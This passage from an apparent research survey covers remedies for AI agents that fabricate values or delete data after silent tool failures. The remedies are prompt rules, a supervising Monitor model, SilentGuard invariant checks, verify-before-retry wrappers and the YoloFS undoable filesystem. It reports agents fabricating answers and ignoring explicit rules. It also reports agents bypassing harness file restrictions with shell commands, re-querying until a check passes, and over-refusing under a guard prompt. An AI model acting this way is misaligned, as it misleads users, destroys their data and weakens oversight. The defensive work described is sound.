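The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. In their RetryRealistic testbed, Kaynar and colleagues told agents to say when data was unavailable and never to make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, and the share of correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 44.9%.

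| Fault | Fabrication without the instruction | Fabrication with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial result | 38% | 40% |

The instruction worked when the agent had seen an error, but not when data were missing and no error appeared. An agent that adds up only half a table can still follow the instruction fully, because every number in its total came from a tool.

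General warnings do little to prevent errors from silent faults. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested several on counting tasks in which a server misapplies a filter and returns a wrong number. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with no guard, 73.3% with a warning that services can return wrong data, and 72.3% with a checklist for inspecting each result.

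The models did better when the prompt described extra queries that would expose the fault and told them to run these before answering. With this prompt, the open-weight models were wrong in 56.2% of runs and three GPT-5.6 models in 4.5%. But the prompt also reduced the GPT-5.6 models' share of correct answers when the server worked properly, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to give a count.

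Written rules can also target destructive escalation. The system prompt of OpenDev, the terminal agent that Bui described in March 2026, includes the rule "do NOT use destructive actions as a shortcut" for when the agent meets an obstacle. Another rule is to find out which process holds a lock file before deleting it, which is the right advice for the `orders.lock` example. Unfamiliar files call for the same care, since they may be the user's unfinished work. Bui's paper describes how OpenDev works and what he learned from building it, but does not report a test of these rules.

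Bui found that agents routinely break system prompt instructions after 30 or more tool calls, so an agent may be much less likely to follow a rule by the time it has met several errors. OpenDev therefore adds short reminders during the run, including separate ones for six types of error.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 56, the agent had not followed an explicit instruction. Some agents ignored a rule they could still read, and others had lost it when the harness shortened a long conversation. These reports don't show how often rules fail, because users rarely report a deletion that a rule prevented.

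### A second model that checks the first

Kaynar and colleagues also built a Monitor, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents it supervised. Once an error appears in a run, the Monitor reviews the agent's work after every step. It can send up to five corrections, such as telling the agent to stop repeating a call that will never succeed.

The Monitor also checks the final answer. An early version asked a model whether the answer was a fabrication, but it vetoed almost as many correct answers (39) as wrong ones (46). A later version replaced this question with four stages, three of which are ordinary code.

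| Stage | What it checks | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding (code) | Whether any of the answer's main values appears in a tool's output | Veto |
| Surface (code) | Whether the answer states a value that code can check | The agent must restate its result |
| Recompute (code) | Whether a sum, average or count matches the rows the agent retrieved | Veto |
| Drift (model) | Whether the answer addresses the question in the task | Veto |

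The recompute stage runs before the grounding stage can veto an answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output. After a veto, the agent can revise its answer and submit it once more.

With the Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama models improved most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% for one and from 33% to 55% for the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. The recompute stage sometimes misinterpreted the task and rejected a correct answer, so a better version might improve results further. The Monitor requires a lot of computation, adding an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with 11 steps by the agent.

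The Monitor outperforms the honesty instruction mostly because it helps agents find the right answer. With no remedy, about 32% of the runs that did not end in a correct answer were fabrications, compared with about 25% with either the instruction or the Monitor. Some of the gain in correct answers may simply come from a stronger model's advice.

With partial results, the Monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift stage, fabrication did not fall (40.7%). In the earlier revenue example, the recompute stage would add up the same half of the rows and get the same wrong total as the agent. Supervision during the run doesn't help either, because it starts only after an error, and a truncated result doesn't contain one. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

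A check on the agent's answer also comes too late to prevent data loss. An agent that copies half a table and deletes the original has done the damage before it submits an answer.

#### Why a second opinion is not enough

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* distinguishes a second model's need for evidence of a fault from its need for the power to act on it. In the experiment, a fixed second model judged whether each count was trustworthy. In some runs, it also received the results of extra queries that could expose a wrong count. The harness either passed the verdict to the agent as advice or used it to decide whether to block the count. The table shows how often the seven agents still gave a wrong count.

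| What the judge saw | Verdict as advice | Verdict blocks the count |
|---|---|---|
| The task, the request and the response | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The same, plus the results of the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

With the extra evidence, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. When its verdict was only advice, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs. In a related test, though, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

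### Checks built into the harness

In SilentGuard, the remedy proposed in the same paper, the harness sends the extra queries, does the arithmetic and determines whether the agent may use the result, all without a second model.

For a count, SilentGuard uses a rule that holds for any service that applies its filters correctly. Let *N*(*A* and *B*) be the number of records that meet conditions *A* and *B*. Then

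*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

Suppose a catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. An agent asks how many passed, but the faulty server ignores the quality-control filter.

| Query | Working server | Faulty server |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour samples that passed | 90 | 120 |
| Tumour samples that did not pass | 30 | 120 |
| All tumour samples | 120 | 120 |
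| Do the first two add up to the third? | Yes | No: 240 is not 120 |

The agent checked only the first question, and 120 is a plausible answer. The harness also checks the other two and detects the contradiction without needing the correct count. It repeats the test for each condition in the query, which takes at most six extra queries in this benchmark.

If the numbers don't add up, the harness runs the request again. If the second result also fails the check, the harness removes the count from the response and tells the agent that the count could not be verified. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two unverified answers, it records that the count cannot be determined.

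The table compares this with milder uses of the same check, on the seven open-weight models.

| What the harness does | Wrong, with a fault | Range across models | Correct, with a fault | Correct, without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warns, and permits the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
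| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 0–4% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had almost no effect, even though it was accurate. Adding permission not to answer greatly reduced wrong counts on average, which suggests that many agents accepted the warning but treated a number as required. Some models still gave a wrong count in more than half of the runs. Withholding the count worked for every model.

It also worked for the three GPT-5.6 models, whose average rate of wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. A warning alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly, from 59.0% to 63.2%. Stronger models may therefore make better use of a warning, though three models from one developer are little evidence.

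Hiding the suspect count from the agent also matters. In another version, the harness accepted only verified counts but left the suspect one visible. The GPT-5.6 models then gave a wrong answer in 33.9% of runs, and the open-weight models in 8.8%. In about half of those cases, the agent had kept sending different queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count. An agent can therefore defeat a check unintentionally while trying to finish its task.

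#### Fewer wrong answers, but few right ones

Agents with SilentGuard avoid wrong answers mainly by not answering. When a fault was present, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% without SilentGuard to 2.4% with it, and guarded agents said in 95.8% of runs that the count could not be determined. If a quarter of tasks had such a fault, an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while an unguarded agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those answers wrong.

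Although "cannot be determined" is a disappointing result in a report, it is usually the better outcome before a deletion, because the records still exist and someone can investigate the count.

The researchers also tried having the harness work out the right count another way. This automatic repair gave 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones on the faults they had designed it for. They then wrote six new faults and ran 216 tests without a model, in which the repair returned 102 wrong counts and marked 49 of them as verified. An agent would have more reason to delete something after a wrong count marked as verified than after one without that label.

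SilentGuard was weaker on the new faults too. It released 53 wrong counts, all from faults that its check could not detect. For example, if a filter for `batch_1` also matches `batch_10`, the count of matching records is too high and the count of the rest is too low by the same amount, so the two counts still add up to the correct total.

Agents recover more often when the harness can report exactly what is wrong with their request. In the earlier test on nine real research services, where the documentation had one filter name wrong, SilentGuard cut wrong counts from 89.8% to 21.3% of runs and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. A simpler check accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The harness compared each request with the service's published list of parameters and rejected any unknown name, so the agent got a clear error instead of a plausible number and could correct the request.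 This check would have caught the `status=expired` mistake in the earlier customer records example, but it doesn't catch a valid filter with a badly written value, such as a date in the wrong format.

#### The check closest to file loss

The paper also lists a check that a later read returns what the agent wrote. This is close to what Gupta wanted Gemini CLI to do, and is the most relevant check for a copy or move that fails silently. But the researchers did not test it, and their results all concern data that an agent reads.

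Some harnesses already require a read before a write. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) blocks the agent from overwriting a file it hasn't read in the current session, and checks a fingerprint of the file's contents to detect changes another program has made since the read. It also detects repeated identical calls, which could help an agent stuck on an error. The study kept these features on in every comparison, so its results don't show whether they prevent losses.

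Such a rule may also have gaps. Zhong and colleagues counted 77 reports in which a shell command bypassed a harness's restrictions on its own file tools. For example, an agent may still be able to delete a file with `rm` when the harness blocks the deletion through its built-in tool.

### Checking before a retry

Lost acknowledgements instead need a remedy that prevents needless retries. In a separate SilentGuard experiment, sending every call twice caused 2.36 repeated bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 under SilentGuard.

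*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* proposes wrapping the tool in code that checks the system's state before any retry. After a timeout or another unclear response, the code waits briefly, then checks whether the intended change is there.

- If the change is complete, the wrapper reports success and does not retry.
- If the state is unclear, it waits and checks again.
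- If the change is missing, it sends the request again with the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

The researchers tested this in August 2026 on two simulated tasks. One required the agent to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other required it to record an invoice. They ran each task 25 times at each of three fault levels, with and without the wrapper. At the highest level, each action had a 35% chance of a timeout and smaller chances of delayed, partial or conflicting updates. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent duplicated an action.

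| Fault level | Customer task, without → with the wrapper | Invoice task, without → with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% → 0% | 32% → 0% |
| Medium | 44% → 16% | 52% → 16% |
| High | 72% → 20% | 76% → 20% |

At the highest level, the wrapper also raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100%. Success on the invoice task was already 96% without the wrapper, but most of those runs contained duplicate writes, which a test of task completion alone would have missed.

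The comparison probably overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the unprotected agent had instructions to retry without checking. An agent with ordinary instructions might check some of the time. The trial also used a small sample and only one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. The paper calls the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, but two of its six results narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

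A separate run on the customer task suggests that checking matters more than retrying. Agents that retried blindly succeeded about 58% of the time and duplicated an action in 42% of runs. Agents that checked and never retried succeeded 80% of the time and duplicated an action in 20% of runs. Agents that checked and then retried if necessary succeeded 72% of the time and duplicated an action in 28% of runs, so retrying brought no visible benefit.

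The wrapper still left duplicates in a fifth of runs at the highest fault level. One likely reason is that some reads returned an old state. A programmer must also define success for each action, which is easier for an invoice than for an arbitrary shell command. The trial measured extra messages and records but did not include an overwritten backup like the one in the earlier timeout example.

### Filesystems that can undo an agent's changes

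Zhong and colleagues assume that agents will keep making mistakes. In 68% of the reports where they could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing were wrong. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved harm that nobody could fully repair. They therefore built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that records what each command does to the files and can undo it.

The agent works on what looks like the user's normal disk, but YoloFS stores every change separately and leaves the original files alone. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed, renamed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits them to the real disk or discards them, because the agent can't commit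 its own changes.

Undoing a change doesn't help if the agent has already read a password and passed it on, so YoloFS also pauses a command that tries to read certain files and asks the user for permission.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a program meant to tidy up code also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the remaining one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks, though its prompt did not tell it to look for destructive changes.

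In one of these eight, a packaging command deleted the project's source code, licence and description. The agent saw the deletions in the list, restored the files and then traced the cause through three levels of scripts.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. The original files were still safe on the real disk, but the user would have had to notice the problem before committing.

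YoloFS did not hinder routine work. With YoloFS, Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 simple file tasks, compared with 98% without it, and asked the user for permission less than half as often.

#### Would it reveal a silent failure?

In all 11 tasks, a command did more than the agent expected. The researchers did not test commands that did less, such as a copy that copies nothing. The list of changes should help there too, because it comes from the filesystem rather than from the command's output or exit code. After a failed copy, the list would be empty. If `mv` renamed a file to `archive` because the folder was missing, the list would show the rename. It would also show changes made by a command whose error messages were hidden with `2>/dev/null`.

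The list would also show where files went. A similar filesystem for Windows would have shown where Gupta's new folder actually was, whichever explanation of the error is right. In the Cursor case, it would have listed about 210,000 deletions, all of which the user could have discarded.

An agent can still misread an accurate list, as the deployment example shows, and a user may approve the list without reading it. Zhong and colleagues found that in 80 of their 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. People who tire of approving single commands may approve a long list of changes at the end just as quickly.

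YoloFS also protects only files. On a supported system, it could have helped in five of the nine losses compared earlier. The other four involved databases or cloud resources, which an agent changes by sending requests to another program or company. Ordinary version control is a weaker substitute even for files. Git doesn't track files outside the project, and an agent can delete the history along with everything else, as happened in the loss involving Windows junctions.

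### Preventing a false belief or limiting the loss

| Remedy | Effect on a false belief | Effect on the loss of data |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty instruction | Doesn't prevent it, but makes an agent more likely to admit a failure it has seen | None shown |
| Rule against destructive shortcuts | None | Might stop a forceful command, but untested |
| Monitor | Corrects some false beliefs, but few that come from partial results | Its check on the final answer comes after any deletion |
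| SilentGuard | Prevents it when the check can detect the fault | Could prevent a deletion that relies on a wrong count, but untested |
| Verify-before-retry | Corrects the belief that a completed action failed | Reduces repeated actions; untested on overwritten files |
| YoloFS | Can correct it after the command has run | Keeps the original files until the user commits the changes |

SilentGuard comes closest to preventing false beliefs because the wrong value never reaches the agent, but somebody must know in advance what conditions a correct result must satisfy. YoloFS doesn't require that knowledge, and it lets a user recover the files even if every earlier check has failed. The two are therefore complementary, though nobody has tested them together.

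Most of these remedies would do little about destructive escalation, which doesn't depend on a false belief. A rule against shortcuts addresses escalation directly, but no published study has tested it. The best-tested alternative, the tool for handing a problem to a person, reduced unsafe requests in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. A reversible filesystem would limit the damage whatever the agent's reason for deleting a file. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and cloud services could offer similar protection.
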